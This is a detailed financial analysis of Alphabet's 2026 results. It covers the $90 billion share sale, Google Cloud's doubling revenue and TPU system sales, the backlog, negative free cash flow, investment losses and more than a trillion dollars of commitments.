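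Faster delivery can simply move spending from one year to another, but Alphabet had said in April that capex would rise significantly again in 2027, and it repeated in July that spending would increase. Ashkenazi told analysts that Alphabet would keep investing more as long as the returns were attractive, according to a Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026).

Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion by the end of June, so the new forecast left $114 billion to $124 billion for the second half of the year. Alphabet already owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had recorded, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier.

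Cutting spending would also have been difficult because Alphabet had $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June, mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory. These exceeded its total backlog of $519.5 billion, although the comparison is imperfect because Google also needs equipment for Search, YouTube and its own models.

### The June share sale

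On 1 June 2026 Alphabet (2026) announced plans to sell $80 billion of shares, including $30 billion to the public. Investors wanted more, so Alphabet increased the public portion to about $35 billion, which took the total to $84.75 billion. The banks handling the sale then used their options to buy more shares, bringing the total to $90 billion, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet's law firm.

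| $ billion | Announced on 1 June | Final size | Received by 30 June, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | 15 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| Convertible preferred shares | 15 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Program for selling shares over time | 40 | 40.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **80** | **90.0** | **49.6** |

The $84.8 billion figure that Gerut and others give for the amount Alphabet raised is misleading. It includes a $40 billion program under which Alphabet had sold no shares by the end of June, and it leaves out the banks' extra purchases. Alphabet had actually received $49.6 billion in cash.

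#### The terms

Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment conglomerate, had been buying Alphabet shares since the third quarter of 2025. It then bought $5 billion of Class A stock at $351.81 a share and $5 billion of nonvoting Class C stock at $348.20. The public paid about 1% more, roughly $355 for Class A and $352 for Class C.

Each preferred share has a face value of $1,000 and pays a dividend of 6.25% a year until about 15 May 2029, when it automatically converts into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares depends on their price at the time. In the series that converts into Class A stock, each preferred share becomes 2.816 ordinary shares if the price is below about $355, 2.252 if it is above about $444, and $1,000 worth of shares if it is in between.

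At a share price of $300, for example, the holder would get $845 of stock. At $400 the holder would get $1,000, and at $500, $1,126. Buyers bear the full loss if the price falls and miss the first 25% of any rise. In return they get a dividend far above the roughly 0.25% that Alphabet pays on its ordinary shares. The preferred dividend costs Alphabet about $1.2 billion a year, which it can pay in stock.

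Alphabet also spent $1.0 billion on *capped calls*, options that let it receive some of its own shares when the preferred shares convert. If the share price has risen by then, the shares it receives offset some of the new ones. Even without the capped calls, the June sales would add at most about 140 million ordinary shares to the 12.1 billion that existed in March, diluting existing owners by just over 1%.

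Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) explained that the $40 billion program is an *at-the-market* offering, in which a company sells new shares on the open market from time to time. Alphabet planned to use about $30 billion of it for taxes on shares that it gives to employees as pay. Employees owe tax when the shares become theirs, so Alphabet withholds some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. It would now sell new shares to replace that cash.

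For this reason Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* argued that the relevant figure for investors was $50 billion, since $30 billion was an administrative change. This usefully corrects the headlines but goes a bit too far. Selling shares to cover the taxes would leave Alphabet with up to $30 billion more cash than paying them from its own funds, and it could spend that cash on data centers.

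#### Why Alphabet needed the money

Alphabet said the other sales were for "general corporate purposes", including AI infrastructure. Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) noted that this was unusual for a company with historically high cash flow. Alphabet's ordinary business brought in $174 billion in cash in the year to March 2026. At the time, the company expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capex in 2026, and more in 2027.

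In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow of $84.9 billion just covered its capex of $80.6 billion. But it also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, chiefly the cloud security company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on investments that have no public market, mostly stakes in private companies. It spent another $5.2 billion on dividends and $12.1 billion on payments connected with employee shares. Altogether, it spent about $69 billion more than its business brought in. Data centers alone would not have produced that gap, so describing the share sale as paying for AI computing is a little too simple.

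Most of Alphabet's record profit came from paper gains on its investments, which gave it no cash to spend. Its SpaceX shares were worth $94.1 billion at the end of June, but it faced restrictions on selling any of them. Alphabet included $80.0 billion of these shares in the $242.5 billion it reported as cash and marketable securities, so the amount it could readily spend was closer to $160 billion.

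That was still a lot of money, and Alphabet could have used more of it or borrowed more. Ashkenazi said in Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) that Alphabet wanted to combine operating cash, debt and new shares to invest heavily while keeping one of the strongest balance sheets in the world. Alphabet has to repay debt even if demand for AI computing disappoints, but it never has to repay ordinary shares. The sale therefore makes Alphabet safer by passing some of the risk to the new shareholders.

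Alphabet also got a good price for the new shares it sold in June 2026, about twice what it paid to buy back shares in the first half of 2025. It spent $28.6 billion on those buybacks, at an average of about $174 a share. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026.

#### Borrowing

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion in June 2026. During those six months it issued $20.0 billion of bonds in dollars and the equivalent of $31.8 billion in sterling, euros, Swiss francs, Canadian dollars and yen. The yen bonds, worth ¥576.5 billion, were its first in that currency. Some of its outstanding bonds pay 6.125% interest and fall due in 2126.

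Alphabet can easily afford the interest for now. Its interest expense was $1.3 billion in the second quarter, about five times as much as a year earlier but only 3% of operating income. It had also taken on risks that do not count as debt. It had agreed, through credit derivatives, to pay up to $43.8 billion if other companies defaulted on certain obligations, in which case it could take over their leases.

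### The July results

Alphabet published its second-quarter results on 22 July 2026. Revenue rose 24% to $119.8 billion, operating income rose 30% to $40.8 billion, and Google Cloud's revenue rose 82%, according to Alphabet (2026). Revenue from Search, still Alphabet's largest business, grew 17%.

Net income was $112.2 billion, about four times as much as a year earlier. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, suggested that no company may ever have reported a quarterly profit of $100 billion or more before. But $99.0 billion of the pre-tax profit came from gains on shareholdings. Excluding such gains in both years, pre-tax profit rose 22%, to $39.7 billion.

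In the same quarter, Alphabet's operating cash flow was $39.1 billion and its capex was $44.9 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion. Free cash flow for the previous twelve months was $53.3 billion, according to BTW Media, but nearly all of that came from the second half of 2025. The deficit widened in the third quarter.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 3% in trading after the results and were down over 7% the next day. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) attributed the fall to investors' concern about Alphabet's "increasingly aggressive" AI spending plans, while Jander attributed it to doubts that the company could pay for them. The new spending forecast probably mattered more than the small deficit, because it implied much higher capital spending in the second half of the year.

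Analysts also questioned whether this spending was producing the best models. On the July call, they asked why the next Gemini model was late and whether Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pichai denied that Google was losing and said it was still at the frontier in many respects. But he added that "there are areas where we've acknowledged we need to improve", naming coding and agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself.

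In early June Pichai told investors to expect Gemini 3.5 Pro that month, and in late July Google was still testing it. Pichai could cite Google Cloud's growth, but that is weak evidence about Gemini's quality, because Google also rents computers to other AI labs and earns money from them even if their models are better than Gemini.

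## Why Google Cloud's revenue doubled

Google Cloud took in $30.71 billion from July to September 2026, up 103% from $15.16 billion a year earlier. This was its fastest growth ever, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026).

| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 15.16 | 24.8 | 30.71 |
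| Operating income, $ billion | 3.59 | 8.81 | 11.12 |
| Operating margin | 23.7% | 35.6% | 36.2% |
| Backlog at end of quarter, $ billion | 155 | 514 | 561 |
| Gemini tokens per minute, billion | 7 | about 22 | nearly 32 |

Alphabet's revenue grew by $25.2 billion over the year, and about $15.5 billion of that, or roughly 60%, came from cloud. *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026), from the Japanese investment blog Lounge Toritaro, gives the same share. Revenue from everything else grew 11%. Cloud's share of Alphabet's revenue rose from 15% a year ago to 24% now.

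The division's profit grew faster than its sales. After the second quarter, investors had worried that the cloud margin had peaked, according to Melissa Otto, an S&P Global researcher whom Gerut cites. The margin rose again in the third quarter, but by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points the quarter before. Over the full year, Google Cloud kept about 48 cents of each added dollar of revenue as operating income. Between the second and third quarters, it kept about 39 cents. Management expects some pressure on the margin in the fourth quarter, when Google will rent more computers from other companies, according to 网易's summary and Chinese translation of the earnings call, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

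### What customers bought

Alphabet publishes only one revenue figure for Google Cloud, so outsiders can roughly rank the sources of its growth but can't measure them. Alphabet said in its earnings release that the leading source was business demand for AI infrastructure and solutions, and that sales of TPU systems also contributed, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

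Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told analysts on the earnings call that the strongest contributor to growth was Google Cloud Platform, or GCP, "with strength in both AI and core GCP". GCP rents out computers, storage, databases and AI models, and doesn't include Google's office software. Kurian's answer is consistent with the release, since GCP includes most of the AI business, but it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of other services.

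#### AI computing

Pichai told analysts that Google was still working to bring more capacity online to meet demand. Customers were already waiting, so any data centers it opened over the summer could start earning money almost at once.

#### Gemini

Use of Google's Gemini models grew faster than cloud revenue. Customers' software processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's interfaces. That was 40% more than a quarter earlier and more than four times the 7 billion that Pichai (2025) reported the previous October.

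This is hard to convert into dollars. At 32 billion tokens a minute, customers would use about 4,200 trillion in a quarter, so an average price of $1 per million would bring Google $4.2 billion. But prices vary widely, even within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on the day of the results, has a launch price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to 王 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*. Text that Google has stored from an earlier request costs 95% less to read, or 10 cents per million tokens.

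At those prices, the same number of tokens could be worth from $0.4 billion to $42 billion a quarter. The top of that range is more than the whole division's revenue, so the true figure must be well below that, but the token count doesn't narrow it much further.

The count is also slightly more recent than the revenue, because Pichai gave the rate at the time of the call, four weeks after the quarter ended. Developers got access to Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of the new series, only in mid-October, and Carbon went first to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. These models can therefore explain very little of the third quarter's revenue, though they will affect the fourth quarter's if they are as popular as Pichai described.

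Kurian said that over the past 12 months, more than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion Gemini tokens, and around 75 had each used at least 10 trillion. He also said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. Customers already using it a year ago had more than quadrupled their spending.

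These thresholds are lower than they sound. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens cost $100,000 and 10 trillion cost $10 million. If every customer had only just reached its threshold, the 2,600 together would have paid Google about $1 billion over the year, three-quarters of it from the 75 largest. Actual spending is presumably higher, but Kurian's numbers are much better evidence that many companies use Gemini than that many pay a lot for it.

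#### Ordinary cloud services and Wiz

Gemini also helps Google sell older products. Kurian said that customers who build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, rent computers to run them, storage for their memories, and databases for the information they need. Some of the growth in "core" cloud services therefore comes indirectly from AI, and it might disappear if customers lost interest in agents.

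Kurian also said that 18 of Google Cloud's product lines now bring in more than $1 billion a year each. This doesn't show how evenly revenue is spread among them. Google Cloud takes in about $123 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, and the 18 lines' minimums add up to only $18 billion. The other $105 billion could be spread over all 18 or come mostly from two or three.

A probably small part of the growth came from Wiz, the cloud security company. Alphabet bought it in the first half of 2026, so all of Wiz's sales count as growth over 2025. Even if Wiz had sales of $2 billion a year, it would have added $0.5 billion in the quarter, about 3% of Google Cloud's increase in revenue.

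### Sales of TPU systems

The newest source of growth is hardware. A *TPU system* is a machine that combines many of Google's TPU chips with the software that runs it and the optical networking that connects its parts. Kurian said Google was "selling much more than just a chip". The latest generation comes in two versions, the 8t for training models and the 8i for running finished models.

Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth. Alphabet did not give an amount, as Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI*, a newsletter post about Google's chips. But Google had no revenue of this kind a year earlier, so anyone who assumes an amount can easily calculate how fast the division would have grown without it.

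| TPU system sales in the quarter, if they were: | Google Cloud revenue without them | Growth without them |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | $30.3 billion | 100% |
| $1 billion | $29.7 billion | 96% |
| $2 billion | $28.7 billion | 89% |
| $3 billion | $27.7 billion | 83% |
| $5 billion | $25.7 billion | 70% |

Google Cloud's revenue was only about $0.4 billion above the level needed to double. Hardware sales made up a "meaningful" part of the $15.5 billion increase, which almost certainly means more than $0.4 billion, so revenue very likely would not have doubled without them. It would still have grown extremely fast. Kurian said growth excluding TPU systems was "very, very strong", which is consistent with every row of the table.

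It is less clear whether the underlying business sped up. Google Cloud grew 82% in the second quarter, and if TPU systems brought in more than $3.1 billion in the third, third-quarter growth without them was below 82%. This comparison slightly favors the second quarter, because the 82% included the first few TPU systems. Quarterly revenue rose by $2.3 billion from the last quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026, then by $4.8 billion and $5.9 billion in the next two quarters. The larger increases began in the same quarter as TPU sales, but that was also Google's first full quarter with Wiz, and the company was opening new data centers throughout.

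The hardware also complicates comparisons with Microsoft. 王 noted that Azure's revenue was still larger than Google Cloud's, but Google Cloud was growing more than twice as fast. Google's figure now includes complete machines as well as office software, so it covers more than the computing Google rents out.

#### Why hardware makes growth uneven

Google generally records the full price of a machine on delivery, so one large order can distort its growth for several quarters. Alphabet's quarterly filing discloses a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a new company that will rent out TPUs (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

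If Google treated the whole contract as a hardware sale and delivered it over two quarters, it would record $8.4 billion in each and nothing afterwards. If the rest of Google Cloud's revenue held steady at $40 billion a quarter, the total would be $48.4 billion for two quarters and then fall 17%, even though no customer had left. If Google instead rented out the same machines for five years at the same total price, it would record about $0.8 billion a quarter.

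Year-on-year growth will also become harder to sustain. From the second quarter of 2027, the year-earlier quarters will already include sales of TPU systems, so Google will have to sell more of them than it did the year before to keep hardware from slowing its growth.

Each sale of a TPU system is a one-off, but revenue from such sales may continue. Management predicted that it would rise markedly in 2027, and Kurian said that all the TPU inventory Google was building up was for contracts that customers had already signed, according to 网易. A chart in Parekh's post shows one analyst's estimate of $138 billion in TPU sales for 2028, which would be more than Google Cloud's total annual revenue at its current rate.

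#### Who buys the systems

Kurian said Google had over "100 significant TPU customers". Most of them probably don't buy machines, since he said customers start by using TPUs in Google's cloud and described their move to complete systems mostly as a future opportunity.

The buyers that Google or the press have named are few and very large:

- **Crux AI.** Blackstone, the American investment firm, announced this joint venture with Google in May 2026 and promised to spend $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts of TPUs, according to Campbell, in *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*. (The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it uses.) Google holds a minority stake.
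- **Oracle.** This rival cloud company is buying TPUs and will offer them to its own customers from 2027. It will be the first major cloud outside Google to do so.
- **OpenAI.** The Information reported in October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, but the financial terms are unknown. It began renting them through Google Cloud in 2025.

These three can't explain much of the third quarter's growth. Crux launched in September and plans to deliver its computing capacity in 2027, Oracle's service starts in 2027, and OpenAI was still only planning its purchase. It is unclear who took delivery of the systems whose sales Google counted as revenue between July and September.

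Google owns part of Crux, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but Crux's money comes largely from others. Besides Blackstone's $5 billion, Crux has a $22 billion bank loan, which it asked the banks in November to raise to as much as $29 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026). The chips and Crux's contracts with its own customers secure the loan.

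Crux may end up with one main customer. Meta, which develops its own AI models, was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux for five years, according to another Bloomberg report, cited in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). That is three-quarters of what Crux plans to rent out in 2027. If the deal goes through, Google will record a sale to a new cloud company, but most of the demand will come from Meta.

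### The backlog

Google Cloud's backlog was $561 billion on 30 September 2026, 3.6 times as much as a year earlier. Alphabet's total backlog was slightly larger, at $567.7 billion, according to its quarterly filing.

Google expects to turn a little over 55% of the cloud backlog, about $309 billion, into revenue within 24 months. That averages $39 billion a quarter, roughly 25% more than Google Cloud took in from July to September. Existing contracts could therefore support considerable growth, but not another doubling in a year. Doubling again by the third quarter of 2027 would take $61 billion in quarterly revenue. To reach that, Google Cloud would have to win many more orders that it could fill quickly, or customers would have to keep using much more than they signed up for.

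The backlog also grew more slowly than revenue in the third quarter (9% against 24%), after growing faster than revenue in early 2026.

#### Anthropic's share

Anthropic is the largest customer whose commitment is public. It has promised to spend $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, according to its S-1, the US filing for an initial public offering. If Alphabet counts all of this in the backlog, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of it. The true share could differ somewhat, because the two companies may count the contracts differently or on different dates.

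Parekh adds up a much larger figure from the same document, roughly $400 billion of spending on Google's chips. That total isn't comparable to Google's backlog, because only the $114.5 billion is definitely a commitment to Google Cloud. The total also includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems that Anthropic arranged through Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, and it isn't clear how much of that money will reach Google. Another $125 billion or more is what Anthropic estimates it could spend on TPUs from 2028 to 2031, with Google and other suppliers.

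Crux's $16.8 billion is another 3% of the backlog. That leaves around $430 billion from other customers, and there is no public breakdown between AI developers and customers such as banks, shops and governments. Meta is close to a separate contract with Google Cloud worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Bloomberg report on Meta's talks with Crux. Meta had not signed it by early December, so it can't be part of the September figure.

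### Whether demand is broad

Alphabet's executives said the quarter showed demand from all kinds of customers. Pichai spoke of "strong demand for our TPU systems across a wide range of customers", and Kurian listed AI labs, capital markets firms, other financial institutions and businesses in general. The sceptical view is that a handful of AI companies and some large hardware deliveries produced most of the growth.

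Most of Alphabet's evidence is counts of customers or products, while the sceptics' argument is about dollars, so both could be right. Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from outside the leading AI labs, and a similar figure from Alphabet would settle most of the question.

In the third quarter of 2025, Google Cloud's revenue was growing at 34% a year. At that rate, it would have been $20.3 billion a year later, $10.4 billion below the actual figure. For the sceptics to be entirely right, AI labs and TPU systems would have to account for all of that difference, which is about a third of the division's revenue.

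This is possible but requires some generous assumptions. If Anthropic spread its $114.5 billion evenly over five years, for example, it would pay Google $5.7 billion a quarter. Anthropic would have to be paying that much already, after paying almost nothing a year ago, and TPU systems would have to bring in another $4.7 billion. Both seem unlikely, because customers usually build up their use of a large contract over time and Google expects most of its hardware revenue in 2027.

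With more moderate guesses of $3 billion from Anthropic and $2 billion from TPU systems, the rest of Google Cloud would have grown by about 70%, roughly twice the previous year's rate of 34%. Other AI labs also rent from Google, so growth from ordinary businesses would be lower, but probably still well above 34%. Most likely, demand from ordinary businesses did speed up, and the large AI companies and the hardware turned very fast growth into a doubling.

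For now, the shortage of machines also makes Google less dependent on any one customer than it appears from the contracts. If an AI lab had rented fewer chips over the summer, Google could probably have rented many of the leftover chips to customers who were waiting. This protection is weaker for the data centers Google is building to fulfill contracts in 2028 or 2029, because nobody knows whether other customers will still be waiting then.

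Anthropic uses rented chips partly to answer requests from its own paying customers, many of them businesses that could have gone to Google directly. Its large bill therefore reflects some of the broader demand for AI, but that demand reaches Google Cloud through a single contract, and Google depends on Anthropic to keep those customers and pay its bills.

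## Why Alphabet's spending exceeded its cash from operations

Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, up from $24.0 billion a year earlier. Rijo reports that its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

Free cash flow was $24.5 billion a year earlier, so it fell by $33.5 billion. Higher capex explains $27.4 billion of the decline. The other $6.1 billion came from a 13% drop in operating cash flow, even though operating income rose 30%.

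### Where the cash went

The table starts from net income and works down to free cash flow. The "other adjustments" are what remains after subtracting the published items.

| $ billion | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Depreciation | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Employees' pay in shares | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Losses (or gains) on securities | −10.9 | 9.0 |
| Other adjustments | 8.5 | 7.2 |
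| Changes in assets and liabilities | 3.8 | −17.4 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **48.4** | **42.3** |
| Capital expenditure | −24.0 | −51.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **24.5** | **−9.1** |

"Changes in assets and liabilities" mostly reflect timing, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet, goods that Alphabet has built but not sold, and bills that it pays early or late. Before these changes, the business brought in $59.7 billion, 34% more than a year earlier. That would have paid for all the capex, even though capex more than doubled, and left $8.4 billion. The changes used $17.4 billion, which made free cash flow negative.

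The largest item was a $7.8 billion increase in "other assets". Customers owed Alphabet $3.9 billion more than at the end of June, income taxes took $3.7 billion, and inventory took $3.2 billion. Accrued expenses, which are costs recorded but not yet paid, used $1.2 billion of cash after adding $8.1 billion a year earlier. That $8.1 billion included a $3.5 billion European competition fine that Alphabet had deducted from profit but not yet paid.

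In 2026 Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine that the European Union had imposed in 2018 over Android, its phone software. An Israeli report on the results, *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* (מנדזיצקי, 2026), lists the payment among the items that reduced the quarter's cash. Alphabet had charged the fine against profit years before, so the payment reduced its cash in 2026 but not its profit. Without the payment, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion.

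Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September, and much of the increase is probably TPU systems that Google has not yet delivered. Google says it already has buyers for these systems, so it should get the cash back when it delivers them, mostly in 2027. But if orders keep growing, Google will be building a larger batch by then, and inventory could keep using up cash for years.

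Analysts had expected a much smaller deficit. According to ifeng's *Alphabet财报* (2026), a Chinese news report, they forecast free cash flow of −$2.7 billion and capex of $55.1 billion, which implies operating cash flow of about $52.4 billion. Alphabet's capex was $3.7 billion lower than they expected, but its operating cash flow was about $10 billion lower. The fine explains half of that $10 billion shortfall if the analysts had not allowed for it.

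Timing effects like these distort a single quarter more than a longer period. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating cash flow rose 13% to $127.1 billion and capex was $132.0 billion, leaving free cash flow of −$4.8 billion. Over the last twelve months, free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion, down 73% from a year earlier.

### What Alphabet bought

Most of the quarter's capital spending went to technical infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). If Alphabet divided the money as it did in the second quarter, it spent roughly $31 billion on servers and $20 billion on buildings and networks.

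Capex was 40% of Alphabet's revenue, up from 23% a year earlier. It exceeded the $39.2 billion operating income of Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, by about $12 billion. For most of Alphabet's history, advertising profits could easily pay for its data centers.

Depreciation rose 49%, twice as fast as revenue, to $8.4 billion. This is less than a sixth of the quarter's capex, so depreciation will rise much further. If servers last six years and everything else lasts 20, one quarter's purchases would add about $1.5 billion to depreciation in every later quarter once the equipment was running. A year of buying at that rate would raise quarterly depreciation by about $6 billion, before subtracting the depreciation that ends on older equipment. Over the past year, quarterly depreciation rose by $2.8 billion.

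Operating income will fall unless the new equipment earns enough to cover these charges, plus electricity and staff. So far it has, but in June Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet in service and that it had not begun to depreciate.

### Cash and debt

A company with negative free cash flow can still end a quarter with more cash if it borrows or sells shares. In the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, probably through the at-the-market program it announced in June. The total of $41.1 billion was $32.0 billion more than it needed to cover its negative free cash flow.

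At the end of June, Alphabet had about $162 billion of cash and marketable securities, not counting its SpaceX shares. The extra $32 billion would have raised that to about $194 billion by the end of September, before dividends, acquisitions, investments in private companies and taxes on employees' shares.

Long-term debt also rose. It was $98.2 billion at the end of June, and the new notes would bring it to about $127 billion at the end of September, before any repayments or currency changes. According to ifeng, long-term debt was up about 479% from a year earlier.

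Borrowing raises a company's cash and debt by the same amount, so it doesn't make the company richer. The $12.4 billion from new shares was enough to cover the $9.1 billion deficit without borrowing.

By the end of June, Alphabet had received $49.6 billion from that month's share sale, more than three times the combined deficits of the second and third quarters. In the first nine months of 2026 it raised about $142 billion from bonds and shares, while its free cash flow was −$4.8 billion. Acquisitions, stakes in private companies, dividends and payments related to employees' shares took about $73 billion in the first half of the year. That leaves roughly $65 billion, minus any such payments in the third quarter. Much of the money raised is therefore for future bills.

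### The loss on shares

Alphabet's net income fell for a reason unrelated to data centers. The table shows figures from Alphabet's results in billions of dollars. The tax and the smaller items are calculated by subtraction.

| $ billion | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 31.23 | 40.58 |
| Gain or loss on shares held | 10.73 | −8.66 |
| Interest and other items | 2.03 | 0.44 |
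| **Profit before tax** | **43.99** | **32.36** |
| Tax | −9.01 | −5.89 |
| **Net income** | **34.98** | **26.47** |

Besides the $19.4 billion swing on shareholdings, interest and other items contributed $1.6 billion less, probably in part because Alphabet now pays interest on much more debt. A lower tax bill offset $3.1 billion of these declines.

After tax, the loss on shares reduced net income by $6.7 billion and earnings by 55 cents a share, according to EconoTimes. Without the loss, net income would have been about $33.2 billion. If the previous year's gain was taxed at the same rate, net income that year would have been about $26.7 billion without it. Reported net income fell 24%, but excluding the gain and the loss, it rose about 24%.

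The 30% rise in operating income also needs adjusting, because the $3.5 billion European fine lowered operating income in the third quarter of 2025. Without the fine, the increase would have been about 17%.

Alphabet's results fell short of analysts' forecasts even without the paper loss. Earnings excluding it were $2.67 a share, while analysts had expected $3.02. Operating income, which doesn't include the loss, was $40.6 billion against a forecast of $43.2 billion, according to ifeng.

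#### How much came from SpaceX

Reports differ on which stakes caused the loss. Lango, whom Gerut quotes, blamed SpaceX. מנדזיצקי blames "mainly" SpaceX in the body of the article, but the summary at the top puts the SpaceX loss at $8.2 billion. That number is the total for Alphabet's "other income (expense)" line, which includes interest and everything else outside the ordinary business. The Korean report *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) attributes the loss to both SpaceX and Anthropic.

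SpaceX was very likely the main cause of the $8.7 billion loss, but its exact contribution is uncertain. Alphabet's SpaceX shares were worth $94.1 billion at the end of June, so a fall of about 9% in their price would be enough to produce the whole loss. The price did fall during the quarter, according to מנדזיצקי. The $8.7 billion is a net figure, so the loss on SpaceX alone could have been larger if Alphabet had gains on other holdings.

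#### Why the loss took no cash

The loss came from revaluing shares that Alphabet still held and took no cash, so Alphabet added $9.0 billion of securities losses back to net income when it calculated operating cash flow, as the first table shows. (This is slightly more than the $8.7 billion loss on the shares, probably because the line covers other securities too.) A year earlier, it subtracted a $10.9 billion gain that had brought in no cash.

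The fall in SpaceX's price reduced Alphabet's profit before tax but didn't affect its free cash flow, which would still have been about −$9.1 billion if the price had stayed the same. Neither the fall in net income nor the negative free cash flow caused the other.

### More than a trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet has committed to spend far more than it has already spent. Rijo puts the commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing at $1.08 trillion, stretching past 2031, but the filing's main items don't add up to exactly that. Purchase commitments and leases that have not started total $1.055 trillion, and guarantees for other companies bring the sum to $1.153 trillion. These items carry very different risks, so the separate amounts are more informative than the total.

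| $ billion | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments and other contractual obligations | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Alphabet's total backlog | 519.5 | 567.7 |

#### Purchases and leases

The purchase commitments include chips, servers, electricity and rights to show video. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) described the June total as a sign of an aggressive push to secure long-term computing capacity. Alphabet added $113 billion in the next three months, more than twice its capex for the quarter.

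If Alphabet paid the $924.4 billion evenly over five years, it would pay about $185 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $180 billion in cash its business brought in over the last twelve months. The payments are unlikely to be even, because companies usually order chips one or two years ahead but sign electricity contracts for much longer.

This money does not come on top of Alphabet's capex forecasts. When a server that Alphabet has ordered arrives, Alphabet stops counting its price as a commitment and records it as capex, or as inventory if Google plans to sell the server. The commitments therefore show how much of its future spending Alphabet can no longer easily cancel.

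Very little of this is on the balance sheet yet, because Alphabet generally records a purchase when it receives the goods and a lease when it can start using the building. The purchases and leases still to come exceed Alphabet's total assets, which were $1,003 billion at the end of September, up from $595 billion nine months earlier.

Google rents computing from other companies, which costs it cash without adding to capex. One supplier is SpaceX, under an agreement that took effect in October, according to מנדזיצקי. These payments are operating expenses, so they will reduce operating cash flow from the fourth quarter.

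#### Guarantees for other companies

Alphabet had $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports, based on the filing, that $48.0 billion of this was for data center leases, up from $16.9 billion in December 2025, and that Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion. The remaining $23 billion or so presumably covers power equipment and similar promises.

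With a *backstop*, Google promises to pay the rent and take over the space if the tenant defaults. This helps developers borrow money to build for tenants that lenders don't fully trust, such as young cloud companies.

This promise is fairly safe for now because Google is short of data centers and could use the space itself. But tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak, and Google would then have to pay for many buildings at once when it needed them least. Companies usually record guarantees on their balance sheets at their estimated value, which is much smaller than the most they might have to pay.

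### What Alphabet plans to spend in 2026 and 2027

Alphabet kept its 2026 capital spending forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion. It gave no figure for 2027 on the October call. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet expects capital spending to rise significantly and will give more detail with its fourth-quarter results, according to EconoTimes.

Fortune's article on the results, by Gerut, puts Alphabet's spending at $200 billion for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027. The $200 billion is the middle of Alphabet's own range. The article gives no source for the $300 billion and says only that it "is expected". ifeng attributes the figure to Alphabet, but the same report wrongly describes the third quarter as the first with negative free cash flow. The $300 billion is most likely an outside estimate, since Ashkenazi put off the details until the next call.

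The estimate is plausible, though. To reach its 2026 forecast, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than in the third. At that pace it would spend $252 billion to $292 billion in a year. If fourth-quarter spending is near the top of that range, Alphabet could reach about $300 billion in 2027 with almost no further increase in quarterly spending.

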